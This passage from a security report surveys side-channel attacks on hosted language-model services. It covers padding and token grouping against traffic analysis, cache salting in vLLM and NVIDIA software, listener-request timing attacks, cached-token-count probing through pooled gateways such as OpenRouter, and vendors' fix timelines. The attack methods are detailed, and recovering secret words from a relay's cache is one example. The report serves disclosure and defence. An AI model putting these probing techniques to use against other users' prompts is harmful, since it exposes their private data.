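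| Maximum padding per message | Reused sequences | Small draft model | Stored conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 49.2% | 100% |
| 6 bytes | 25.6% | 26.8% | 90.4% |
| 12 bytes | 13.6% | 11.6% | 75.6% |
| 24 bytes | 8.4% | 5.2% | 48.0% |
| 48 bytes | 3.6% | 4.8% | 27.2% |

Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. For the first two methods, 48 bytes of padding nearly eliminates the leak. The third has a higher success rate and more stable patterns, so padding leaves much of the signal intact. The right amount of padding therefore depends on how the service generates text, which outsiders usually don't know. A vendor could make existing padding less effective by switching to a faster decoding method.

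Microsoft's judgment seems reasonable if the attacker is an internet provider scanning everyone's traffic with the methods of 2025. That judgment does not justify telling a journalist or a dissident who is already under surveillance that padding has solved the problem. The *NetEcho* attack on services with such defenses is another reason for caution.

### Protection from grouped tokens

Google and Anthropic are not listed among the companies with fixes, but both sent several tokens per message when McDonald and Bar Or tested them. Grouping tokens gives an eavesdropper fewer message sizes and time gaps to measure. In simulations with several highly exposed models, grouping five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models, but not for GPT-4o mini.

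Among real services, the number of tokens per message was a less reliable guide to the attack's score. The attack scored about 99% against Alibaba, which sent 4.4 tokens per message, and 77.5% against Amazon's Nova Pro, which sent about one. Group size also made little difference among Google's models. The attack scored 84.0% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18 tokens per message, and 83.5% and 81.9% against two Gemini 1.5 models that sent about 55. McDonald and Bar Or had a third less training data for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its true score may be higher.

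Padding would probably help Google's users less than Anthropic's. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, an attack using timing alone scored 83.4%, almost as high as one using both packet sizes and timing, so padding, which hides the sizes, would leave most of the leak. For Claude 3 Haiku, timing alone scored 80.0% and the combination 91.2%, so padding could remove a larger part of the signal.

Carlini and Nasr had already found that grouping tokens gave Claude less protection than it first appeared to. Their timing attack on Claude 3 Opus initially succeeded only 60% of the time, because the server sometimes put several tokens in one message, so the gaps between messages no longer matched individual tokens. But each token came in its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so the message size revealed how many tokens were inside. Once they used this to correct for the grouping, they could distinguish their two test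 prompts every time.

Google and Anthropic probably group tokens for convenience, not as a defense, so either company could stop without treating it as a security decision. A change like the one in OpenAI's API, from two tokens per message to one, could then expose their users.

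## Cache isolation in serving software and vendor documentation, 2025 to 2026

In May 2025, three months after the Stanford audit appeared, vLLM's developers published a fix that lets an operator keep customers' cached prompts separate. The fix is opt-in, so by default a vLLM server still shares one cache among all its users. NVIDIA also made isolation opt-in in its serving software. By October 2026, however, the large commercial services OpenAI, Anthropic and Fireworks all documented that they limit each cache to one organization, workspace or account by default.

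### How a salt separates two users

vLLM divides each prompt into blocks, normally of 16 tokens, and stores the keys and values for every full block. It finds a stored block again by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes. As vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains, each block's hash covers the tokens in the block and the hash of the block before it. An operator can also mix a cache salt, an extra value, into the first hash:

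h₁ = hash(salt, tokens in block 1)

h₂ = hash(h₁, tokens in block 2)

Suppose Alice and Bob work for rival law firms that use the same server. Alice asks for a summary of a draft merger agreement. Bob has a copy of the draft and wants to know whether Alice's firm is working on it. If he submits his copy and neither request carries a salt, it produces the same hashes as Alice's, so the server reuses her cached blocks and Bob's reply starts sooner than it otherwise would.

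If the operator attaches one secret salt to Alice's requests and another to Bob's, the two values of h₁ differ, and so do all the later hashes, because each depends on the one before. Bob's request misses the cache and takes as long as if Alice had never sent the document. Alice's follow-up questions still hit the cache because they carry her salt. In *Architecting secure prompt caching*, Verma and Servan-Schreiber (2026) compare the salt to an invisible first word on every prompt.

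The operator chooses whether to assign one salt per person, which gives each user a separate cache, or one per company, which lets colleagues share a cache. vLLM's *Security*, a guide for operators, recommends long random values instead of user names or account numbers. If Bob can set the salt on his own requests and guesses that Alice's is "alice", he can send the draft with her salt and measure the same early reply as before.

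### A flaw listed as fixed

The timing leak in vLLM is tracked as CVE-2025-46570. GitHub's advisory, *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching*, dated May 28, 2025, rates it low severity. The advisory reports a test of vLLM 0.5.1 running a compressed Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters on one NVIDIA A100. The testers measured how well response times separated cache hits from misses. Their score was the chance that a randomly chosen hit came back faster than a randomly chosen miss, so guessing would score 0.5. The score was 0.571 with a one-token match and 0.99 with an eight-token match.

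The testers obtained the second figure after reducing the block size to two tokens. At the normal size of 16, an eight-token match doesn't fill a block, so it produces no hit. The test shows that the time saved on eight tokens is measurable on a large model in a laboratory, but not that an attacker can check eight-token guesses against an ordinary vLLM server. The developers' security guide gives the same 0.99 without mentioning the block size.

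MITRE's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025), the official catalog entry, scores the flaw 2.6 out of 10 and describes it as patched in version 0.9.0. But the developers' remedy is salting, and requests without a salt can still share cached text. An operator who installs 0.9.0 and changes nothing else is as exposed as before, though a security scanner that checks version numbers will report the server as safe. With AMD's isolation mode, too, operators could have the fix without being protected.

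Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46570* lists no mitigation that meets the company's standards for ease of use, wide applicability and stability.

vLLM's developers have a better argument for an opt-in fix than AMD had. Many vLLM servers belong to a single organization with no outsiders to keep apart, and the software usually receives requests from the operator's own front end, which may not pass on who sent them. It can't give each customer a salt if it doesn't know who the customers are. The developers could still have made the safe behavior the default by reusing cached text only when a request carries a salt. That would have slowed down every existing server until its operator changed the configuration.

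Song and colleagues wrote to developers of open-source serving software in September 2024, about eight months before the advisory. The response time is still hard to calculate, because the CVE record lists the discovery as "unknown" and doesn't connect the fix to any of the academic groups.

### NVIDIA's software and SGLang

NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, a competitor to vLLM, also reuses cached blocks across requests by default and accepts an optional salt. In *KV Cache System*, NVIDIA presents the salt as a protection against "prompt theft attacks" and suggests using a user ID or tenant ID. vLLM's developers warn against such predictable salts. An ID is safe as long as the operator's own software attaches it and customers can't set or change it.

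Another TensorRT-LLM default, which operators can disable, may help an attacker by letting the software reuse part of a cached block when only some of its tokens match. Song and colleagues' simulations suggested that matching only whole groups of tokens makes guessing much harder, so partial reuse could weaken that protection.

Dynamo, another NVIDIA product, distributes requests among many copies of a serving program. Operators can set the salt in an HTTP header, which overrides any salt in the request body. If the operator's gateway writes the header after checking who the customer is, Bob can't choose Alice's salt. NVIDIA warns that the salt doesn't verify identity, so the gateway has to do that. Requests without a salt still share the cache.

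In November 2026, Dynamo's support for salting was less complete for SGLang, which both Song and colleagues and Wu and colleagues had attacked in the laboratory. Salting worked only in development builds of Dynamo, for ordinary text generation with two recent SGLang versions. NVIDIA did not guarantee this for several other configurations, including dedicated workers for images and other media. One packaged image with an older SGLang version rejected salted requests with an error, which is safer than ignoring the salt and leaving the operator to believe that the caches are separate.

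NVIDIA has also advised application developers, who often can't configure the server. Its *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache*, which cites the Stanford audit, uses a travel assistant as an example. A user asks for an itinerary for Orlando in August. An attacker tries different cities and months, and faster replies reveal first the city and then the month. If the application adds the current date after the question, the attacker can also find out which day the user asked.

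NVIDIA recommends putting a random session identifier right after the application's fixed instructions and before anything private. All users can still share the cached instructions, but nothing after the identifier matches anyone else's prompt. This allows more cache reuse than a cache salt, which isolates the instructions too. But the instructions can still be guessed in the way Song and colleagues demonstrated, so the method suits applications whose instructions aren't secret.

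### Two hosts that use salts differently

Companies that rent out open models can either set the salt themselves or leave it to customers. W&B, which hosts models and sells tools for machine-learning developers, leaves it to customers. They can add a salt to any request, but without one, requests that begin with the same text may share a cache on common infrastructure. For some models, W&B also reports how many of a prompt's tokens came from the cache. If that count includes text another customer cached, an attacker could use it to detect that text without timing responses.

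Tinfoil, the host where Verma and Servan-Schreiber work, separates customers by default. It introduced discounted prompt caching in July 2026, later than many competitors, because it wanted to deal with the timing leak first. If a customer doesn't set a salt, Tinfoil derives one from the account's API key, the password-like code that identifies its requests.

Tinfoil also tries to protect customers from Tinfoil itself. It runs models inside secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer designed so that the operator cannot read their contents. A salt based only on the API key would weaken this protection, because Tinfoil knows every customer's key for billing, and an employee could submit guesses under a customer's key and time the replies. Tinfoil's client software therefore creates a secret on the customer's device and encrypts it so that only the enclave can read it. The enclave combines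 this secret with the customer's identity to choose the cache. Customers who don't use Tinfoil's software get only the salt based on the API key, which protects them from other customers but not from Tinfoil.

Verma and Servan-Schreiber considered using a new secret for every session but rejected it as the general rule. Coding agents, for example, often begin each session by reading the same file of project instructions, and the service would have to process that file again each time the secret changed.

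### What the large vendors document

The table shows the widest group that shares a cache by default. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) checked the documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic and Fireworks in late October 2026.

| Service | Default cache scope | As of |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Organization | October 2026 |
| Anthropic's own API | Workspace | October 2026 |
| Claude models on Microsoft Azure | Workspace | February 2026 |
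| Claude models on Amazon Bedrock | Organization | February 2026 |
| Claude models on Google Cloud | Organization | February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | User | Fall 2024 |
| Fireworks, shared service | Account | October 2026 |
| Fireworks, dedicated deployment | Everyone who uses the deployment | October 2026 |

The three cloud rows cover only Anthropic's Claude models, not the OpenAI embedding model that shared its cache across Azure in 2024.

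On February 5, 2026, Anthropic began giving each workspace its own prompt cache. Before that, everyone in a customer's organization could share cached prompts. The change covered Anthropic's own API and Claude models on Azure, but Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud continued to share caches across each organization.

Anthropic said the change would keep data separate between workspaces. It didn't mention timing attacks or explain why it acted then. The change came 16 months after the Stanford team notified the company. It moved in the direction the team recommended but didn't go as far as per-user caches. The change may have been a delayed response to the research, or business customers may have asked for it.

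With the narrower scope, a company can put its legal and sales teams in separate workspaces so that neither can test guesses about the other's prompts. Previously it would have needed two organizations.

Separating caches by workspace can also cost more. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists a price of $10 per million tokens to write to Claude Fable 5.2's five-minute cache and $0.20 per million to read from it. If five teams share one cache and use the same 100,000-token handbook within five minutes, they pay $1.00 for one write and $0.02 for each of four reads, or $1.08 in total. If each team has its own workspace, each pays for its own write, and the total is $5.00.

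### Fireworks names the attack

Fireworks keeps a separate cache for each account on its shared service "to prevent data leakage and timing attacks". OpenAI and Anthropic have similar limits, but Sun and Xiao name only Fireworks and vLLM as citing timing attacks.

This is also evidence of a real change, because the Stanford audit found that Fireworks shared a cache among all customers. Fireworks is therefore probably one of the providers that changed something after the disclosure but weren't named by the researchers. It hasn't published a date for the change, so its response lag is unknown.

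Fireworks has a different default for dedicated deployments, where a customer rents GPUs for its own use. All requests to a deployment share one cache. Fireworks acknowledges "a minor risk of a timing attack" if the customer's application serves many people, and lets the customer attach a different isolation key, which works like a salt, to each user's requests.

This default makes sense when all the requests come from one company's staff. It is riskier when the customer runs a public chatbot, because the users are strangers to one another and only the developer can set the key. Developers could also confuse the key with the user or session identifier that Fireworks asks them to send. Fireworks uses that identifier to direct related requests to the same machine, but only the isolation key guarantees separate caches.

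Isolating caches by account or workspace does not protect people whose requests reach the vendor through a single account, as happens with gateways that pool their customers.

### The savings that isolation gives up

Separate caches require more computing power, and how much more depends on how much different users' prompts overlap. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on real prompt collections in which 9% to 60% of requests shared an opening with an earlier request from the same user, and up to 30% shared one with a request from a different user. Per-user caches would still allow reuse within each user's requests, but not across users.

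Pennas and colleagues tried to recover some of the performance lost when users' caches are kept separate. Their system, built on vLLM, lets users share cached text until a second user's request matches it, then flags the text and limits further reuse. Compared with complete separation, this produced up to 70% more cache reuse and up to 30% lower latency. These are best cases, but a vendor might be tempted to relax the separation for gains of that size.

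Another option is to keep one global cache but hide the cache hits. The simplest way is to delay replies to cached prompts, a compromise that Gu and colleagues had mentioned.

### Why slowing down a hit does not hide it

In November 2026, Sun and Xiao, at Johns Hopkins University, showed that this disguise fails because the saved time can be detected through other requests. A serving program can process only a limited number of tokens in each step. It takes requests in order of arrival and never idles while work is waiting. When it finds part of a prompt in the cache, it skips that work and gets to the requests behind it sooner.

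An attacker can therefore ignore the reply to the guess and time other requests sent just after it, which Sun and Xiao call listeners. On an otherwise idle server, the attack needs only four requests, each asking for a one-token reply. The limit on their test machine was 2,048 tokens per step. As an example with invented lengths, suppose the attacker sends these, in order:

1. A filler request of 4,096 tokens, which occupies two full steps.
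2. The guess, made up of 16 tokens that may be in the cache and 48 new ones.
3. A first listener of 2,000 new tokens.
4. A second listener of 2,048 new tokens.

| Step | If the 16 tokens are in the cache | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Filler | Filler |
| 3 | 48 tokens of the guess and all 2,000 of the first listener | 64 tokens of the guess and 1,984 of the first listener |
| 4 | All 2,048 tokens of the second listener | The last 16 tokens of the first listener and 2,032 of the second |

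When sixteen tokens are missing from the cache, the first listener moves to a later step. In the experiment, the listener's reply arrived about 153 milliseconds after the filler's when the text was cached and more than 300 milliseconds after it when the text was not. The guess finishes in step 3 either way, so its own timing reveals almost nothing about whether the text was cached.

Sun and Xiao measured success as the attacker's advantage:

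advantage = P("cached" | text is cached) − P("cached" | text is not cached)

Each term is the probability that the attacker answers "cached" in that situation. Answering at random gives an advantage of 0, and a perfect attack gives 1. With a 16-token match, timing the guess gave an advantage of 0.07, while timing the listeners gave 0.987. Delaying the reply to the guess would have hidden the weaker signal without affecting the stronger one.

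A busy server is harder to probe because other customers' requests fill part of each step, so the attacker sends groups of listeners before and after the guess and counts how many steps the listeners take to finish. Sun and Xiao replayed recorded customer traffic from Azure on their own vLLM server. At up to half the server's capacity, a single attempt detected texts of 256 tokens or more with an advantage of at least 0.98. At three-quarters of capacity, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, partly because the server had sometimes removed the victim's text to free memory.

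The attack confirms a guess about a whole text but does not extract an unknown one. Even its few false alarms make a positive answer less reliable when most guesses are wrong. Sun and Xiao conservatively estimate that a positive answer is right at least 62% of the time if one guess in 100 is in the cache, but only at least 14% of the time if one in 1,000 is. Each attempt on a busy server takes about 20 to 176 requests in a short burst, so an attacker may need several accounts to stay within a provider's rate limits.

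Random delays on every reply would help only if they were very long. Sun and Xiao had to add average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, about 9 to 16 times the time the listeners gained, to reduce the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server. The selective sharing in CacheSolidarity also leaked, because the first match between two users still behaves like any other hit. The listeners detected it with an advantage of about 0.98. The flags gave the attacker a second signal, because they change how much of a later prompt the server can reuse.

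Sun and Xiao also proved a more general limit. Any benefit that customers can observe from text strangers have cached, such as a faster reply or a lower bill, reveals information about that text. Reducing the leakage therefore reduces the benefit customers can get, and if nothing leaks, only the provider can keep the savings.

In principle, a provider could achieve this by calculating when each reply would have been ready without cache sharing between customers, then holding the reply until then. The GPU would sit idle instead of doing the skipped work, which would save some electricity, but the provider couldn't use that time to serve more customers. It would also have to add a small safety pause whenever a cache hit might have occurred, because it can't predict exactly how long the skipped work would have taken.

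A vendor that returns to a global cache therefore can't promise customers both faster replies and complete privacy. Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each group of people who trust one another, and say a provider that shares its cache more widely should make this an explicit option and state the risk. They did not test any deployed service. Commercial systems may have larger step limits, which would restrict the attack to longer texts, or may spread requests across many machines, so a single guess would often reach a machine that doesn't hold the victim's text.

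## Gateways that pool customers under one account, 2025 to 2026

Limiting each cache to one organization separates two customers' prompts only if the provider treats those customers as different organizations. Many developers buy access through a gateway, also called a relay, which offers many companies' models through one account, instead of buying directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a popular commercial gateway, of more than 10 million users and 200 trillion tokens a month. By default, OpenRouter sends its customers' requests under its own accounts with the providers. Two studies found that this let unrelated customers detect each other's cached prompts, even at providers that kept their direct customers' caches separate.

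### One account, many customers

Suppose Alice and Bob, the rival lawyers in the vLLM example, each open an account with the same gateway. Alice sends her 8,000-token draft merger agreement. The gateway checks her API key, charges her account and forwards the draft to the provider using its own key. The provider stores its computation on the draft in the cache for the gateway's organization.

Two minutes later, Bob sends his copy of the draft. The gateway treats Alice and Bob as different customers, but both requests reach the provider under the same organization, so the provider reuses Alice's cached work. The provider reports that about 8,000 tokens came from the cache, and the gateway passes this number on to Bob because cached tokens are cheaper. He can therefore detect the cache hit without timing the reply.

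Bob learns only that some customer of the gateway recently sent the draft, not that it was Alice. He may learn little from this if the gateway has millions of users and the document is widely circulated, but he could learn a lot if the gateway serves five law firms.

### CacheProbe's six routes

Between November 12 and December 8, 2025, Ryan Fahey of Northeastern University tested this in *CacheProbe*, using accounts he controlled. He sent requests to OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly, through OpenRouter's default route, and through OpenRouter with his own provider keys. He tested each route with the "victim" and "attacker" both on the same account and on different accounts, for a total of six set-ups per provider.

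Fahey took 250 pairs of measurements for each set-up. In each pair, he first timed a new random prompt of 4,096 tokens. The victim then sent another such prompt, and Fahey timed the attacker's copy of it, which changed only the last 205 tokens. He compared response times using the same statistical test and strict threshold as the Stanford audit, and also recorded any cached-token counts. The table shows the results when the victim and attacker used different accounts.

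| Provider and model | Direct | OpenRouter's default route | OpenRouter with customers' own keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq, gpt-oss-20b | No sharing detected | Cache hits in 100% of tests | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | No sharing detected | Cache hits in 4.8% of tests | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks, Qwen3 8B | No sharing detected | Clear timing difference | No sharing detected |

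At Groq and OpenAI, the evidence for sharing came from token counts, because the timing differences were too small or inconsistent to pass the threshold. When both of Fahey's roles used one Groq account directly, cached prompts were slower than new ones, averaging 0.77 seconds compared with 0.46. At Fireworks, the evidence came from timing. Through OpenRouter, prompts that another account had cached averaged 0.39 seconds, compared with 0.43 for new ones.

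The OpenAI result is the weakest. Fahey counted caching as detected through token counts only if more than half of the requests showed a hit, and about 12 of 250 did. But two random prompts of this length would almost never match by chance, so even 12 hits are good evidence that the accounts sometimes shared a cache. Fahey doesn't explain the low rate. OpenAI keeps cached prompts on individual machines, so the attacker's request may usually have reached a machine without the victim's prompt. Alternatively, OpenRouter may have divided its traffic among several accounts.

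The tests with customers' own keys are the best evidence that the shared account caused the leak. In them, requests still went through OpenRouter, but the provider saw two organizations instead of one, and the sharing disappeared.

### Had the earlier fixes held?

Fahey's direct tests are encouraging, but they are limited evidence about the fixes that followed the Stanford audit. The leak that Gu and colleagues found at OpenAI was in an embedding model. Fahey tested GPT-4o mini, which already had an organization-wide limit in 2024, so his result shows only that this limit was still in place.

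The Stanford team detected no caching at Groq, so Groq had no fix to confirm. It seems to have separated customers' caches when it introduced caching, or at least by late 2025.

Fireworks provides the best evidence of a lasting fix. The Stanford team had found that Fireworks shared caches among all its customers, but Fahey found no sharing between accounts. They tested different models, but Fahey's result agrees with Fireworks' documentation. His timing test also detected caching within one Fireworks account, so it would probably have detected sharing between accounts. He didn't test the other five services that had shared caches among all customers.

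### OpenRouter's response

Fahey first contacted OpenRouter on November 14, 2025, two days after he began testing, and sent a draft of the paper on December 12. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to his code, which was private at the time. Fahey sent an invitation and heard nothing more. He presented the work at a workshop in May 2026 and published the code and data.

OpenRouter doesn't appear to have announced a fix. As of December 2026, its guide to prompt caching explains how it routes requests to get more cache hits, but not whether customers share a cache. OpenRouter sends a customer's later requests to the provider that served the earlier ones. This "sticky routing" doesn't separate customers, because two of them can be routed to the same provider. An attacker can also turn it off by specifying a provider.

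One detail in the guide suggests that OpenRouter could do more, because it can already attach a customer-specific value to a request that it sends under its own account. OpenRouter sends Z.AI, a Chinese model developer, a key derived partly from the customer's account, so that related requests reach the same cache. OpenRouter presents this as a way to increase cache hits and makes no promise about privacy. It is unclear whether Z.AI uses the key to keep customers apart.

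### KeyPooling's wider survey

In August 2026, Sun and colleagues, at Johns Hopkins University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, reported that OpenRouter customers could still read from each other's caches. They relied on cached-token counts instead of timing, which allowed them to test a route with four requests:

| Request | Cached tokens if customers share a cache | Cached tokens if they don't |
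|---|---|---|
| Alice sends a new random prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Bob sends the same prompt | 1,408 | 0 |
| Alice sends it again | 1,408 | 1,408 |
| Bob sends an unrelated prompt | 0 | 0 |

Alice's second request shows whether the provider cached the prompt. If that request also reports zero, a zero for Bob might mean only that caching failed, so the researchers called the result inconclusive.

On one OpenRouter route, the researchers found sharing in all five trials with the default set-up and in none with customers' own keys, which matches Fahey's result. They then looked at 28 closed models that appeared in OpenRouter's daily top 50 during the week ending August 1, 2026. They found sharing on at least one route for 12 models and no sharing on the tested route for one. Results for another 11 were inconclusive, and they hadn't tested the remaining four with their latest method.

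Those 12 models carried 33.7% of the 28 models' token volume, but only 7.1% of OpenRouter's total. These percentages show that the leak affected popular models, but they don't measure how much traffic it exposed, because OpenRouter may serve one model through several routes and the researchers used only one pair of accounts.

Sun and colleagues also ran five open-source gateways that companies can install themselves: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. By default, none of them assigns each customer a separate provider account. When two customers used one provider account, all five gateways let them share cached prompts at both OpenAI and Anthropic. At Anthropic, this affected only requests with caching turned on.

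Buying more provider accounts doesn't separate customers unless the operator also changes how the gateway assigns accounts. Three of the five gateways choose an account anew for each request, so an operator who adds ten accounts to one of them would spread each customer's prompts over ten shared caches.

A gateway can also keep customers separate for one provider but not for another. Sub2API's general OpenAI connection let customers share a cache, while its connection for xAI's Grok models kept them apart by creating a separate value for each customer. If one gateway sends requests through another, the second can undo the first one's protection by replacing the customer's identity. A company therefore can't judge a gateway by its name or by testing a single model.

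The researchers tested six smaller relay services run by other operators and found sharing at five. At the sixth, they found no sharing in one direction, and the result in the other was inconclusive. They gave the services code names because disclosure was still under way, and they report no replies from vendors. Some relays resell access to consumer subscriptions, which the subscription providers' terms generally prohibit. Those relays are especially hard to fix because the subscriptions have no setting for separating users.

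### Recovering unknown words from token counts

Network delays had helped defeat the Stanford team's attempts to extract unknown prompts, but they don't affect cached-token counts. Sun and colleagues used these counts to recover eight unknown words through a commercial relay that ran a Grok model.

The researchers' victim account sent a known passage of about 960 words followed by the secret words. The attacker knew that each secret word was one of four possibilities. At the first position, guesses of "genius", "picnic" and "kitchen" each returned 1,126 cached tokens, while the correct word, "bone", returned 1,127. The attacker added "bone" to the known text and moved to the next position.

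Each guess also enters the cache, so Sun and colleagues tried every guess on a second passage that the victim had never sent, to measure the effect of the attacker's own requests. They recovered all eight words, one of 65,536 possible sequences, with 258 requests in about 54 seconds. Half of those requests repeated the attack without a victim, as a check.

This was a favorable case. Two later attempts with eight possible words at each position had to stop because a response unexpectedly missed the cache. The researchers estimated that recovering eight words from a list of 2,048 would take 98,370 requests with the same checks. Only one of the 11 Grok models they examined on one relay consistently reported cached tokens one at a time. They found no reliable way to extract arbitrary text from a commercial service.

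OpenAI's newer models are harder to attack this way. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and later models reuse a prompt only up to certain points, usually the end of a message or a place the developer has marked. An attacker would normally have to guess a whole message before seeing any change.

Confirming a guess is still realistic, and coding agents make it easier. Providers usually cache only long prompts, often 1,024 tokens or more, but coding agents put long instructions and tool descriptions before the user's request, so even a short private message can be part of a cached prompt. Sun and colleagues collected 17 publicly available sets of instructions from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and each was long enough to be cached by itself. An attacker can copy these instructions and add a short guess about what the user wrote.

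### Provider or gateway?

Fahey describes a gap in responsibility. The provider reasonably treats one organization as a group of people who trust each other, while the gateway may not know how the provider's cache works. That explains how the leak arose, but a gateway that has received a report of the leak has less of an excuse.

Only the gateway knows which customer sent each request, and only the provider controls the cache. The gateway therefore has to pass on some form of the customer's identity, and the provider has to keep caches separate on that basis. How much a gateway can do alone depends on the provider:

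| Provider | What a gateway could use to separate customers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | A workspace for each customer | 100 workspaces per organization |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | An organization for each customer | Workspaces don't separate caches |
| OpenAI | A different "prompt_cache_key" for each customer | OpenAI says it helps, but gives no guarantee |
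| Fireworks | A different isolation key for each customer | The gateway has to add it |

A gateway with 50 customers could give each one an Anthropic workspace, but OpenRouter could not, because dividing 10 million users evenly among 100 workspaces would still put 100,000 in each. OpenAI creates additional organizations only on request, so Sun and colleagues conclude that a large gateway can choose which customers share a cache but can't give everyone a separate one.

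A key for each customer would avoid this limit. Both studies described OpenAI's "prompt_cache_key" as a routing hint, which influences which machine handles a request but doesn't guarantee separation. But in a small test where a modified version of NewAPI created a secret key for each customer, Bob got no hits on Alice's prompts in three trials, and Alice could still reuse her own. When the gateway let both customers choose the same key, Bob got a hit every time, so the gateway has to set the key itself, as with vLLM's salts.

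By November 2026, OpenAI had strengthened its description of the key, saying that different keys separate cache reuse and help "prevent cache-hit probing across customers". When Sun and colleagues consulted the documentation in August, it described the key's effect on routing and hit rates. OpenAI doesn't say why it changed the description or mention either study. It describes the benefit mainly as separate "cache accounting", which leaves some doubt about whether the key hides differences in timing as well as token counts.

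Fireworks guarantees that its isolation keys keep caches separate. Bifrost, another gateway, converts the "prompt_cache_key" in a chat request into Fireworks' isolation key. This protects an application's users if its developer sets a different key for each one.

Anthropic would have to add a similar field, or allow many more workspaces, before a large gateway could separate all its customers. Until then, the gateway could put a random marker at the start of each customer's prompts so that the prompts no longer match anyone else's. But the model would also read the marker, and in Sun and colleagues' tests on local models, two kinds of marker reduced correctly completed tasks from 100 out of 100 to 79 and 85. A small test with a commercial model found no such harm.

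Complete separation is also expensive for coding agents. Sun and colleagues estimated it would cost 2.3 to 3.1 times as much as sharing everything. If customers shared only the public instructions, as in NVIDIA's method, the extra cost would be 1.7% to 2.5%. These figures come from simulated coding-agent traffic and typical prices, so a real gateway's costs could differ. They still suggest that a gateway could protect private text while keeping most of its savings, if the provider let it choose where the separation begins.

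OpenRouter's customers can already protect themselves by supplying their own provider keys, but they then need an account with every provider they use. They can also avoid caching sensitive prompts. Anthropic's models cache a prompt only if the request enables caching. For GPT-5.6 and later, OpenRouter explains how to turn caching off, but only as a way to save money on prompts the customer will send only once.

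## How quickly and how openly vendors responded

Most hosted services with known fix dates acted within five months of hearing from researchers, and several acted within two. AMD took eight months to begin releasing its protection, and OpenRouter has not announced a fix after more than a year. The typical response was probably slower than the known dates suggest, because many vendors never said when, or whether, they changed anything.

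### The responses side by side

The table lists vendors in the order that researchers or coordinators notified them. "On" means the fix protects customers who change no settings. Vendors with the same entries share a row.

| Vendor and leak | Told | Fixed | Response lag | Default | Scope of the fix | Where announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD, GPU memory | September 2023 | From May 2024 | 8 months to the first fix, 21 for the MI210 | Opt-in | Listed GPUs and processors | Security bulletin |
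| Apple, GPU memory | From September 2023 | Unknown; one iPad by January 10, 2024 | Unknown | On | A17 and M3 chips, at least one iPad | Statement to CERT/CC |
| Qualcomm, GPU memory | September 2023 | By January 11, 2024 | At most 4 months, to device makers | On once installed | Some devices | Researchers' post |
| Imagination, GPU memory | Unknown, September 2023 or later | December 2023 | Under 4 months, to chip makers | On once installed | Driver kit 23.3 | List of affected versions |
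| Google, GPU memory | Unknown | January 16, 2024 | Unknown | On | Chromebooks with AMD or Qualcomm chips | Release notes |
| OpenAI, reply timing | January 2024 | None reported | Unknown | – | – | – |
| Cloudflare, token lengths | About February 1, 2024 | By March 14, 2024 | At most 6 weeks | On | Workers AI and AI Gateway | Own post |
| OpenAI, token lengths | About February 1, 2024 | By early March 2024 | About 1 month at most | Unknown | Not stated | Researchers' paper |
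| Microsoft, token lengths | About February 1, 2024 | By early March 2024 | About 1 month at most | Unknown | Not stated | Researchers' paper |
| Anthropic, Perplexity, Writesonic and CKSource, token lengths | February 2024 | None reported | Unknown | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, reply timing | April 2024 | None reported | Unknown | – | – | – |
| vLLM, shared cache | Possibly September 2024 | May 2025 | About 8 months, if so | Opt-in | Version 0.9.0 onward | Security advisory |
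| OpenAI, shared cache | October 2024 | By February 2025 | Under 5 months | On | One embedding model | Researchers' paper |
| Fireworks, shared cache | October 2024 | By December 2025 | Unknown, under 15 months | On | Shared service | Documentation |
| Anthropic, shared cache | October 2024 | February 5, 2026 | 16 months, if this was a response | On | Own API and Claude on Azure | Documentation |
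| Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Lepton AI, Perplexity and Replicate, shared cache | October 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Nowhere by name |
| OpenAI, Whisper Leak | June 2025 | August 2025 | About 2 months | On, with an opt-out | Text streamed by the API | Documentation |
| xAI, Whisper Leak | June 2025 | August 2025 | About 2 months | Unknown | Not stated | Researchers' paper |
| Mistral, Whisper Leak | June 2025 | September 2025 | About 3 months | On | Streamed replies | Researchers' paper |
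| Microsoft, Whisper Leak | June 2025 | October 2025 | About 4 months | On | Models hosted on Azure | Own post |
| OpenRouter, pooled accounts | November 14, 2025 | None reported | Over 12 months so far | – | – | – |

Both opt-in fixes, AMD's and vLLM's, are for products that customers run themselves. Every hosted service in the table whose default is known turned its fix on for everyone, although Fireworks still leaves isolation within a dedicated deployment to the customer.

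### Two lags worked out

For Whisper Leak, McDonald and Bar Or give months but no days. They began notifying companies in June 2025, and they date OpenAI's fix to August and Microsoft's to October:

OpenAI: August (month 8) − June (month 6) = 2 months

Microsoft: October (month 10) − June (month 6) = 4 months

Each result could be almost a month too high or too low. If OpenAI heard on June 30 and had its fix running on August 1, it took 32 days. If it heard on June 1 and finished on August 31, it took 91. Microsoft's range, calculated the same way, is 93 to 152 days. On these dates alone, OpenAI could have been almost five times as fast as Microsoft or only two days faster.

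On August 7, OpenAI released the version of its Python library that introduced the padding field. If its servers began padding that day, OpenAI took 38 to 67 days to respond and was at least 26 days ahead of Microsoft.

Microsoft's starting date is also somewhat uncertain. McDonald and Bar Or worked there and knew about the leak before the formal notices went out. The four months run from those notices, and the researchers don't say when they first told the engineers responsible for Azure.

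### What a lag can hide

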